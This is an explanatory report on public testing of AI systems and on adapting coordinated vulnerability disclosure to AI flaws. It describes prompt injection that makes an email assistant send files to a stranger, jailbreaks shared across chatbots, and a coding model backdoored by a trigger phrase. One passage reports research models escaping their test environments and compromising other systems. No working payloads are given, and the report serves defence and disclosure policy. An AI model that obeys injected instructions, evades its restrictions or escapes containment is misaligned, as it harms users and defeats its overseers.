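# Public evaluation of AI systems under responsible disclosure: requirements and problems of scale

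## What public evaluation of an AI system means and why it is wanted

Public evaluation of an AI system is testing that is open to people outside the developing company, with results meant to be published. The testers include people who study AI at universities, professional security researchers, and people with no technical training. They look for faults, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or an AI agent that sends its user's private data to a stranger. Publishing a fault as soon as it is found could hurt the product's users, so public evaluation borrows the practice of coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, from software security. The finder first reports the fault to those who can fix it, then publishes once it is fixed or an agreed time has passed.

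### Models, systems and kinds of test

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A deployed AI system is that model together with the product, filters and tools through which people use it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, which matters when somebody reports a fault. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface (API) or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a survey of fault-reporting forms and a design for a better one, that they need to know which of these the tester used before they can repair a fault. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises much current testing for examining only the model and missing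 faults that appear once it is part of a larger product.

"Evaluation" covers several activities that people often confuse. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To benchmark a chatbot that plans meals, a tester might ask it and its competitors the same thousand questions and count the correct answers. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail. The tester tries to coax the chatbot into giving harmful advice and switches to another approach when one does not work. An audit of the company's practices need not involve talking to the chatbot. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an auditor as a qualified party who examines an organisation's activities, records and technology to establish whether its statements are true or whether it meets a standard. An auditor might, for example, interview staff about who approved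 the chatbot's release.

Legislators have so far shown more interest in audits than in open testing. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found no law in force that requires a developer to admit third-party evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor its customer.

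Testers' findings can be described as flaws, vulnerabilities or incidents, and these terms have different meanings. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on a system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. An incident is an event in the world in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. A meal planner that recommends a poisonous plant has a flaw, and if somebody eats the plant, that is an incident. Both can occur without an attacker, which is one reason the vocabulary of computer security does not cover everything that can go wrong with AI.

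### Three senses of "public"

People call an evaluation public when anyone may join it, its results are published, or it serves the public interest. Existing evaluations often have one of these properties without the others.

OpenAI's security bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports but does not make those reports public by default. As of July 2024, its rules authorised testing by anyone who followed the policy. They also required finders to keep the details confidential until the company's security team released them, which OpenAI aimed to do within 90 days of receiving a report.

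By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before release in a test that the public could not join. It published a disclosure of the conditions it had worked under, which readers could learn from.

The US government tests AI models for a public purpose, but it does not test them openly or, at present, publish the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, examines models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments, though it continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, CBS News' *White House framework for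 testing AI models remains hidden* reported. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

An exercise can be public in all three ways. In autumn 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US standards agency NIST ran a red-teaming event that any adult resident of the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) presented the event to a security conference as a model for other countries.

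### How outsiders test today

Outside testing currently takes five forms. In the first, unaffiliated researchers choose their own target, often work through an ordinary account, and write up what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that the procedure for AI faults amounted to writing a paper and posting it online, whereas professional testers of ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, reported his remarks. In the second, open events such as the NIST exercise gather many people for a limited time to work on set tasks.

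Bug bounties run continuously and pay by result, but they are not always public. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. It excluded most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, those in biology, OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme with rewards of up to $50,000, whose members must apply, be selected and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

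Contracted evaluators test on terms agreed with the developer. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company with some of the access its staff have. The consulting firm Accenture is to do this at Anthropic under an arrangement announced in September 2026. OpenAI said the same month that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had named no partner and set no access terms. Government institutes are the fifth form, and two of them, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, have tested models before release.

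Across these five, greater access tends to come with less openness. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators see only what an ordinary user sees, and the few who see more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely learns.

### The case for public evaluation, and the objections

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee every use of their systems.
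2. Developers have reasons to understate faults.
3. Outsiders have no other way to check what developers claim.
4. Publication lets users and governments act.

All four are partly true, and the objections to them do a good deal to decide what kind of public evaluation is worth having.

Developers can hardly foresee every use of a product that has users in nearly every country and trade. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers miss critical flaws especially when people use a system in settings nobody considered during development. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house teams are often too alike and favour the developer's own categories of harm over those users might name. Their Singapore exercise tested for bias across nine countries and languages, which few company teams could cover from their own experience. According to *Reality Check* (2025), public participants do not need skill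 in attacking systems, because they are useful for finding unusual uses and cultural failures that experts would not think to look for.

A crowd is not necessarily good at finding flaws. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some paid crowdworkers reused a single template, asking for an insulting word for one group after another. They earned more by finishing more tasks, so thinking harder about each attempt would have reduced their pay. Brundage and colleagues note that the results of red teaming depend on skill. For attacks that need expertise in biology or computer security, a few specialists are probably more useful than several hundred volunteers. But the template problem came as much from piecework pay as from the crowd, and an open event can help find specialists. Humane Intelligence picked the red teamers for its next exercise from the 30 highest scorers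 among its 457 entrants.

The evidence that developers understate faults is more mixed than critics sometimes suggest. Companies compete on speed and capability while deciding whether their own product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a release early. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources published afterwards, most of them by third parties. They found that the developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and that it was declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said that these disclosures lost priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

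This looks more like neglect than concealment, and companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Writing in the journal *Science*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz gave the companies credit for disclosing this. A company also benefits from finding a flaw before it causes an expensive incident. A weaker form of the premise still holds even if nobody acts in bad faith, because anyone who chooses what to measure leaves gaps, and a developer's gaps will tend to fall where an answer brings in no customers. Outside evaluators also have interests of their own. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

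Outsiders mostly have no other way to check a developer's claims. Companies advertise the safety of their systems based on internal red teaming, but Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) points out that they do not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Holz observes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened with the escaped research models.

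Holz's example also shows a limit of public evaluation. Those were research models, so public testing of released products would not have caught them. Brundage and colleagues take this objection furthest. They argue that some dangerous systems may run only inside the company, that some details ought to stay secret, and that a product's outputs may reveal little about how it produced them. They therefore want auditors with deep, confidential access, and regard outside testing as valuable but insufficient. Consistent with this, Reuel and colleagues found that third parties covered bias and harmful content better than developers did, but that only developers could speak with authority about the origin of training data, the labour behind content moderation, or costs. Public evaluation can check how a released system behaves, but checking how it was built or what the company runs internally requires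 access from the company.

One objection to the last premise, that publication lets people act, is that it also informs attackers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the options for disclosure and acknowledges that saying nothing, even about whether an assessment took place, best protects against exposing vulnerabilities. Problems can also be fixed without publication. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release, and a private report is enough for that when the recipient is willing to act on it.

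A private report helps only the party that receives it. Buyers and policymakers mostly rely on published results because they do not run their own tests. If several developers' systems share a flaw, it may stay unfixed at every company except the one that got the report, since recipients do not pass reports on by default. The recipient may also choose not to fix a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Culafi in 2023 that OpenAI's non-disclosure rule was "shortsighted" because the public should hear about any such problem.

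There are options between full publication and silence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. At the most open level, researchers publish code, data and results. At more restricted levels, they share sensitive prompts only with vetted people who repeat the work, or they register that a restriction exists, give the reason, and release the material once the risk has fallen. Homeland Security News Wire's commentary on the US framework, *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, similarly argues that details that would help an attacker can stay classified, while the criteria for the tests and the definition of a covered model could be public at little risk. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay or withhold particular details, but a poor reason to hide that a test took place.

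### What public evaluation needs

Six requirements follow from the case as it stands after these objections.

- Disclosure rules, which settle who hears of a flaw first, how long the finder waits, and what stays out of print. Carlini's difficulty in 2024 was that a flaw in a model offered through an API also affects every company that builds on it, and no norm told him which of them to notify.
- Permission. Stanford HAI found in 2025 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research and that companies often suspended researchers who reported flaws. It asked for safe harbors, promises or laws that protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, prosecution or loss of their accounts.
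- Access to the system, to information about it, and to enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators often get little of any of these. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, although the voluntary standard it follows puts the time often necessary at 20 or more.
- Money for testers' time and computing, preferably from somebody with no stake in the result.
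- Report channels that people can find. Even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where a report should go, according to Longpre and colleagues, and a developer may have two or three separate addresses for different kinds.
- People to check the reports. This work, called triage, means discarding invalid reports and ranking the rest, and AI makes it laborious because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a report that outside text can hijack a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so someone has to run it repeatedly to find out.

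## How software security discloses vulnerabilities

Proposals for disclosing AI flaws mostly start from the rules of software security. Researchers and companies in that field have argued for more than 25 years about what people should do when they discover a vulnerability.

### Private, public or coordinated

The finder can keep the vulnerability private, publish it at once, or coordinate, which means telling those who can fix it and publishing later.

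Some vendors, the companies that make or maintain the affected product, prefer secrecy because it protects trade secrets and avoids bad press. Some finders also prefer it, hoping that attackers will not notice a flaw nobody mentions. *Disclosure Choices* describes both motives. It is part of a guide by CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC adds that there is little data on how well secrecy works because the cases stay hidden.

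The best-known argument for withholding information about vulnerabilities came from Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre. In October 2001, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had done billions of dollars of damage, he accused the security community in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* of supplying the worms' writers with blueprints. He was objecting to published step-by-step attack instructions, so his argument supports withholding technical details more than it supports hiding that a flaw exists.

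The security writer Bruce Schneier favored publishing everything, an approach known as full disclosure. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), he accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities. He made his case more fully in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), arguing that secrecy depends on two false assumptions: that attackers cannot find the flaw themselves, and that companies will spend money fixing flaws the public has never heard of.

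Google's experience supports him on both points. For more than a decade, its researchers let vendors decide when a vulnerability became public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding vulnerabilities in widely used software. The team also saw growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same vulnerabilities.

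None of this shows that a finder has to publish immediately. Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) objected that Schneier had missed something: the threat of disclosure is what moves vendors. A finder who names a publication date and then waits can exert much of the same pressure, and users have a chance to install a fix before attackers read the details. This answers much of Culp's complaint as well as Schneier's, and it is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure with a deadline. (Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated" for the older practice in which the vendor sets the date, but CERT/CC also uses it for disclosure with a deadline.)

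### The procedure, step by step

Two international standards describe the procedure from the vendor's side. ISO/IEC's *Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually cited by its number, 29147, covers receiving reports and publishing fixes. ISO/IEC's *Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), or 30111, covers the work in between. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* adds the duties of everyone else involved. The most recent official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued in July with the National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Together, these documents give seven steps.

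1. **Finding.** The finder discovers the vulnerability and exploits it only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists.
2. **Report.** The finder sends the vendor a description, a small demonstration called a proof of concept, and an estimate of the impact. The vendor's duty is to have an address that outsiders can find. CISA recommends a file called security.txt on the vendor's website, which both people and programs can read.
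3. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor replies, ideally within two or three business days. CISA advises keeping reports away from ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident.
4. **Triage.** The vendor checks that the vulnerability is real and ranks it against others by risk.
5. **Fix.** The vendor writes a patch or finds a workaround, looks for other vulnerabilities of the same kind, and lets the finder check the result. That check matters, because Project Zero has several times received a first patch that was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.
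6. **Publication.** The vendor and often the finder publish an advisory giving the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. If the vendor fixes the vulnerability without mentioning it, far fewer users are likely to install the update.
7. **Catalogue number.** The vulnerability gets an identifier in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can refer to the same problem by the same name. Vendors with the authority to issue numbers usually do so for their own products, and the advisory should carry the number.

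A coordinator is optional when one finder and one vendor work well together. It becomes useful when the vendor does not answer, the two sides disagree, or several vendors have to act together. The coordinator checks the report, finds the right contacts, helps set a disclosure date, and may publish an advisory itself. It can also refuse a case. CERT/CC posts a vendor's statement alongside its own account even when the vendor disputes that account.

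The standards do not set a deadline for disclosure, and the deadlines now in common use come from finders and coordinators. The only element ISO/IEC 29147 requires in a vendor's disclosure policy is a contact method; a disclosure timeline is optional. CISA tells vendors to state a time frame but does not say how long it should be. Both ISO standards are being revised. ISO/IEC registered the new edition of 29147, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, as a project in October 2025. Its draft scope covers anyone who practises disclosure, whereas the current edition addresses vendors. Comments on a working draft of the new 30111, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, closed in February 2026.

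### Why there is a deadline

Without a deadline, a vendor has little reason to fix a vulnerability quickly. A patch takes engineers away from work that brings in revenue, and customers cannot complain about a vulnerability they have not heard of. Users bear the risk that an attacker will find it. A publication date shifts some of the risk to the vendor, because customers will learn if it had the report and did nothing. The vendor cannot simply forbid publication. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which requires US federal agencies to have disclosure policies, notes that anyone holding information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time.

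CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would disclose vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps that limit today. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help. When the rule appeared, critics argued that the limit was too long. One told Government Technology that it helped attackers, who did not need 45 days. Project Zero allows 90 days, and the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the security company VulnCheck allows longer still.

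| | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using it | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case | Negotiable, especially if a technical standard must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 days if the vendor commits to a fix in that time |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Project Zero's figures suggest that deadlines work, at least for Project Zero. It counted 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the vulnerabilities within 90 days and another 238 in the extra fortnight, while the remaining 60 became public without a patch. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines. An unknown finder could not count on the same treatment, and some of the fast fixes may have delayed work on other people's reports. Fixes for Google's own products are sometimes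 late too. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, had six from 2026 that were past their deadline without a fix, and five of them concerned Android or Google's Pixel phones.

One objection to publishing an unfixed vulnerability is that it endangers users. Project Zero replies that it usually reveals one link in a chain of vulnerabilities, and that an attacker able to build the rest could probably have managed without its help. It has seen no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse reports published before a patch and those published after. This answer is reasonable for well-defended software, where an attack needs several vulnerabilities at once, but much weaker for a flaw that can be exploited alone. Project Zero itself observes that attackers who use published material prefer design errors and other bugs that need little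 extra work.

### One report, two vendors

Suppose a finder who follows Project Zero's rules reports a vulnerability on 1 March. The 90 days end on 30 May.

A responsive vendor acknowledges the report by 4 March, confirms the problem, and releases a patch on 20 April. The finder publishes the technical details on 20 May, because the rules give users 30 days to install a fix released by the deadline. If the vendor needs until 10 June and says so before the deadline, the finder can extend it to 13 June at the latest. The finder then publishes the details by 29 June, 120 days after the report.

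The second vendor never answers. The finder tries other addresses and on 15 April asks CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC accepts the case and tries to reach the vendor the same day, so its own 45-day deadline also falls on 30 May. That day the finder publishes the details, although there is no patch. This vendor's users are worse off than the first vendor's, but they can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, and they now know that the vendor did not respond to the report.

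A vendor may also reply that it will not fix the problem, in which case Project Zero immediately publishes the bug with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Project Zero reasons that a bug the vendor does not consider worth patching does not need to be kept secret. It reports that vendors have assessed its reports more carefully as a result.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it publicly names the vendor and product within about a week of each report and says when the deadline expires, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). In the example, that notice would appear by about 8 March. The trial is meant to alert companies that build on the affected product and will have to pass the eventual fix to their own users.

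Willis maintains that the notice will not help attackers. But CERT/CC warns, about such information in general, that knowing a vulnerability exists in a certain component can sometimes be enough for a determined person to find it. The notice probably reveals more when the product it names is narrower. Project Zero's public list has entries as broad as "Windows" and as specific as libhevc, a single library for handling video.

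### Many vendors at once

One vulnerability can affect hundreds of companies if they all build on the same component. If every party talks to every other, N parties have N(N−1)/2 separate conversations, which is 45 for ten parties and 4,950 for a hundred. CERT/CC therefore usually acts as an intermediary and talks to each party separately, which keeps the number of conversations equal to the number of parties.

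A coordinator cannot remove the risk of a leak, however. An embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before publication, lasts only as long as every party keeps quiet. If each of n parties independently has a probability p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* calculates this for a p of one in a thousand. The chance of a leak is about 1% with ten parties, 10% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand.

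The one-in-a-thousand chance that any one party leaks is only an illustration, but a thousand parties is a realistic number. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about vulnerabilities in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and believes it missed some. At the same odds, an embargo among that many parties would leak about four times in five. Each vendor may also have several people working on the case, and the risk grows with time, so CERT/CC considers a short embargo more reliable protection than a short list of recipients.

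The parties also work at different speeds. The maker of a component usually wants to announce a patch as soon as it is ready. But as CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* explains, that can expose people who use other companies' products that contain the same component but do not yet have the fix. Coordinators sometimes decide not to notify a particular vendor at all.

CERT/CC and Project Zero handle this trade-off differently. Before publication, CERT/CC shares a report with trusted parties who can help fix the problem, and sometimes with operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally tells only the vendor responsible for the fix and declines requests from other affected organisations. It says wider sharing has raised the risk of leaks, slowed the release of patches and led to inconsistent choices about whom to include. Its approach is simpler when one vendor can fix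 the problem for everyone. It had to make an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, vulnerabilities in computer processors, and extended the deadline to 216 days.

### A disclosure policy is not a bug bounty

A disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a vulnerability, which tests the vendor allows, and what happens after a report. It often includes a promise not to sue. A bug bounty adds payment, which CISA treats as optional.

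Being paid a bounty does not give the finder a right to publish the vulnerability. HackerOne hosts bounty programmes, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lets a programme choose "Undeclared", which means that the programme does not claim to follow standard coordinated disclosure. OpenAI's security bounty paid finders, but the company kept control of publication. CISA advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements, and VulnCheck refuses to take part in programmes that prohibit disclosure.

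Many AI companies have neither a policy nor a bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure documents of 264 companies whose products depend substantially on AI and found no reporting channel at 96 (36%). Some of the other 168 offered little more than an email address.

### What the scheme assumes

Coordinated disclosure works when the vendor can reproduce the vulnerability, somebody can fix it, and the fix reaches users.

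Vendors first try to reproduce a reported vulnerability because triage depends on it. Conventional software follows instructions that people wrote, so the same input under the same conditions usually gives the same result. A good proof of concept can therefore settle whether a report is true, and the vendor can run it again after the patch to check whether the problem is gone. A vendor that cannot reproduce the failure has no good way to tell a real report from a false one, or a working patch from a run in which the failure happened not to occur.

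A disclosure deadline also depends on someone being able to fix the vulnerability. It can hurry a vendor that has the code and the engineers, but it cannot produce a fix that nobody knows how to write. CERT/CC's policy accounts for this by allowing more time when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or to core parts of an operating system. If a product no longer has a maintainer, publication can warn its users but will not produce a patch.

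The last assumption fails more often than the high rate of fixes suggests. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the maker of a component has a fix ready but the companies that sell finished devices have not yet built it into their products. A phone owner remains exposed until the update is on the phone. Project Zero's list has a column for the date when the first known user's device received protection. In early November, the list showed 57 reports from 2026 as resolved and included that date for 11 of them.

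## Which AI failures the disclosure rules fit

Software disclosure rules suit some AI failures almost unchanged. Other failures break at least one of the assumptions behind those rules, because they come and go, nobody knows how to fix them, or no attacker was involved. No agreed standard sets waiting periods for AI flaws, so a finder has to reason from the purpose of the software rules. In most cases, the finder can decide when to publish by asking whether publication would help an attacker and whether there is a fix worth waiting for.

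### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" the same way, but they note that safety engineers use the term "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" when they are considering a threat to software.

If a pharmacy's chatbot sometimes recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller, that flaw is a hazard, because a customer may follow the advice. If a stranger can make the chatbot reveal other people's prescriptions, that flaw is a vulnerability.

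The difference affects how long a finder should keep quiet. Attackers could use the details of the prescription leak, so a period of secrecy protects customers. News of the wrong dose endangers nobody, and customers are safer the sooner they hear it. After an incident, the people harmed need to know first. The first questions on the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed are therefore whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody with bad intent could use it.

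### Failures that happen only some of the time

Suppose a finder asks the pharmacy's chatbot the same question 200 times and gets the dangerous dose in six answers. The observed failure rate is 3%, but 200 trials give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

A vendor that tries the question ten times will probably see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 74% for ten trials at a 3% rate. At that rate, the vendor needs 99 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and it needs more than 200 if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval. Failing to reproduce the problem in ten attempts is therefore weak evidence against the report. A useful report gives the number of trials as well as failures, and a vendor should run at least as many trials before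 rejecting the report. A vendor that sees three failures in 200 trials has reproduced the problem, even though its rate is half the finder's.

It takes more work to show that a fix succeeded. Suppose the vendor changes the chatbot, repeats the 200 trials and gets no failures. If the failure rate were still 3%, that would happen by luck about once in 440 attempts, so the change probably helped. But a true rate of about 1.5% would still produce no failures in 200 trials one time in twenty. At that rate, customers asking 10,000 such questions a day would get about 150 dangerous answers. After a run with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the vendor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%. Customers learn much more from a report of no failures in 3,000 trials than from a statement that the problem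 is fixed.

How low an attack's success rate must be before it stops mattering depends partly on whether the attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, and a program can make 300 attempts quickly. That attack would not qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty, which requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time. The threshold spares the company a lot of expensive checking, but it also excludes attacks that someone could automate.

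These figures apply only to the exact question tested, on the same version of the system. A filter that catches the finder's wording may miss a paraphrase, so a fair retest includes new wordings that the vendor did not use when it built the fix.

### When there is a fix to wait for

The disclosure rules fit most easily when an AI agent leaks data. Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, and instructions hidden in a message make it send the user's files to a stranger. The finder can demonstrate this with two accounts of their own, and the company can reduce the danger without retraining the model, for example by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends a file.

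The finder should tell the company that runs the assistant. If another developer made the underlying model and the fault seems to lie there, the finder should tell that developer too. That is not always obvious from outside. Piao and colleagues want companies that build on other firms' models either to forward such reports or to say which AI services they depend on. It is reasonable to wait the usual 90 days before publishing, or about a week if attackers are already using the flaw. The finder can then publish the affected product, how the attack works, and the failure rates before and after the fix, but should leave out the exact hidden text if it still works on other assistants.

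A safeguard failure shared by many models is harder to handle because several vendors must each make their own fix. Suppose one style of prompt gets past the restrictions of five companies' chatbots. Because companies do not pass reports on to each other by default, the finder should notify all five on the same day, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to do it, and set a single publication date. That date should be fairly soon, to limit the risk of a leak.

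Some of the companies may do nothing. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier disclosure in which Boucher and Anderson reported that a single invisible character could disrupt several commercial language systems. They got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. If that happens again, the finder can still publish which systems failed and how often, along with a general description of the weakness, which is enough for buyers to act on. Publishing the working prompts would mainly help people who want to misuse the unfixed systems.

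### When secrecy protects nobody

Biased answers rarely involve an attacker, and a single answer is seldom enough to prove bias. Suppose a tool for screening job applicants recommends 50% of 1,000 men and 45% of 1,000 equally qualified women. The gap is five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 9.4. With only 200 applicants in each group, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

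The finder should tell both the developer and the employers known to use the tool, since an employer can stop relying on it the same day. A few weeks is enough for them to check the method and point out mistakes. Waiting for a fix before publishing makes less sense, because the bias harms applicants in the meantime and the details wouldn't help an attacker. The finder can publish the method, the results and most of the test cases, keeping some back for the retest because a developer that has seen every case could correct only those and leave the bias in place elsewhere.

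False legal advice calls for even less delay. If a chatbot tells tenants they have 30 days to contest an eviction when the law gives them ten, some may lose their homes while the finder waits to publish. The finder should first tell the organisation offering the chatbot, which can post a correction or block the topic within hours. The finder should also report the error to the model's developer and say where the user was, since the right answer depends on local law. After a few days the finder can publish everything, including the question, the wrong answer, the correct rule, and the date of the test.

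However, correcting one answer does not stop the model from inventing other rules. The developer and the public would learn much more from the model's error rate on several hundred legal questions than from one embarrassing example.

### When no fix can reach everyone

Some dangerous capabilities are part of what a model has learned. If a tester finds that a chatbot can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer can add filters, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw it, but has no patch that removes the knowledge and leaves everything else intact. Google Project Zero's practice of publishing at once when a vendor declines to fix a bug would be reckless here, because the danger may be worth keeping secret even though nobody can patch it.

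The tester should tell the developer and a government institute with the right expertise, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The technical details should have no publication date. That removes the usual deadline pressure on the developer, so the tester should instead set a date for a public statement saying that the test took place, how serious the result was, and what the developer has done about it. Thirty days would be enough for a developer to restrict access or explain why it has not.

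Open weights cause a different problem. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the developer. The developer can release a corrected version, but it cannot take back the old copies or make people install the new one.

What to publish depends on who is in danger. If a coding model inserts a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears, the people running the model are at risk, and a warning is the only remedy that can reach the copies they already have. The finder should tell the developer and the sites that host the file, allow a few weeks for a replacement, and then publicise the affected versions as widely as possible. If the flaw is instead an easy way to strip out the model's safeguards, many of the people who would act on the details want the safeguards gone. The finder should tell the same parties but publish only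 that the safeguards fail and how badly. That cannot protect anyone from the copies already in circulation, but it may influence whether the developer releases its next model the same way.

### Material that is illegal to possess

An image generator may produce sexual images of children. Laws in many places impose strict liability for this material, so a person can commit the offence without intending harm. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing the evidence, or submitting it with a report, may be illegal. They compared 12 reporting systems and marked only the AI Incident Database's form as giving guidance on this. Google's vulnerability programme sends researchers to a separate route for reporting illegal content.

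Their own form begins with a question about such material. A yes stops the ordinary submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. A finder should contact those authorities immediately, without saving, copying or forwarding the images. The finder can describe the product, version and settings to the developer in words, preferably after taking legal advice. Nobody outside should try to reproduce the failure, so the advice about hundreds of trials does not apply. The finder can eventually publish that the system produced illegal material and whether the developer has acted, but never the images or the prompts.

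### What companies accept

The study by Piao and colleagues, which found no reporting channel at 36% of 264 AI companies, is also the best evidence of which of these reports companies will accept. The researchers drew the companies from lists of AI products by the analyst firm Gartner, then recorded which AI flaws the disclosure policies named and whether each flaw was eligible. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI risks in their policies.

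The flaws that policies named at least seven times were these:

| Type of flaw | Times named | Times accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 (100%) |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 8 (100%) |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Information disclosure through unexpected behaviour | 9 | 7 (78%) |
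| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The numbers are small, and the percentages describe only policies that mention the flaw, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of AI flaws that break a familiar security rule but are much less willing to accept complaints about what the model said. They would usually welcome a report about the leaking email assistant but not one about the false eviction deadline.

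Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) explain how to report AI flaws, although eight of these offer only a separate address and no reward. The 115 "silent" companies (44%) accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Silent companies do not always refuse AI reports. The code editor Cursor, for example, had patched AI vulnerabilities although its policy had no rules for AI. The other 103 companies (39%) are "restrictive", nearly all because they have no reporting channel and a few because they explicitly reject AI reports. The policies date from 2025, and some have changed. OpenAI was among the eight that offered only a separate address and no reward, and it has since opened its public safety bounty.

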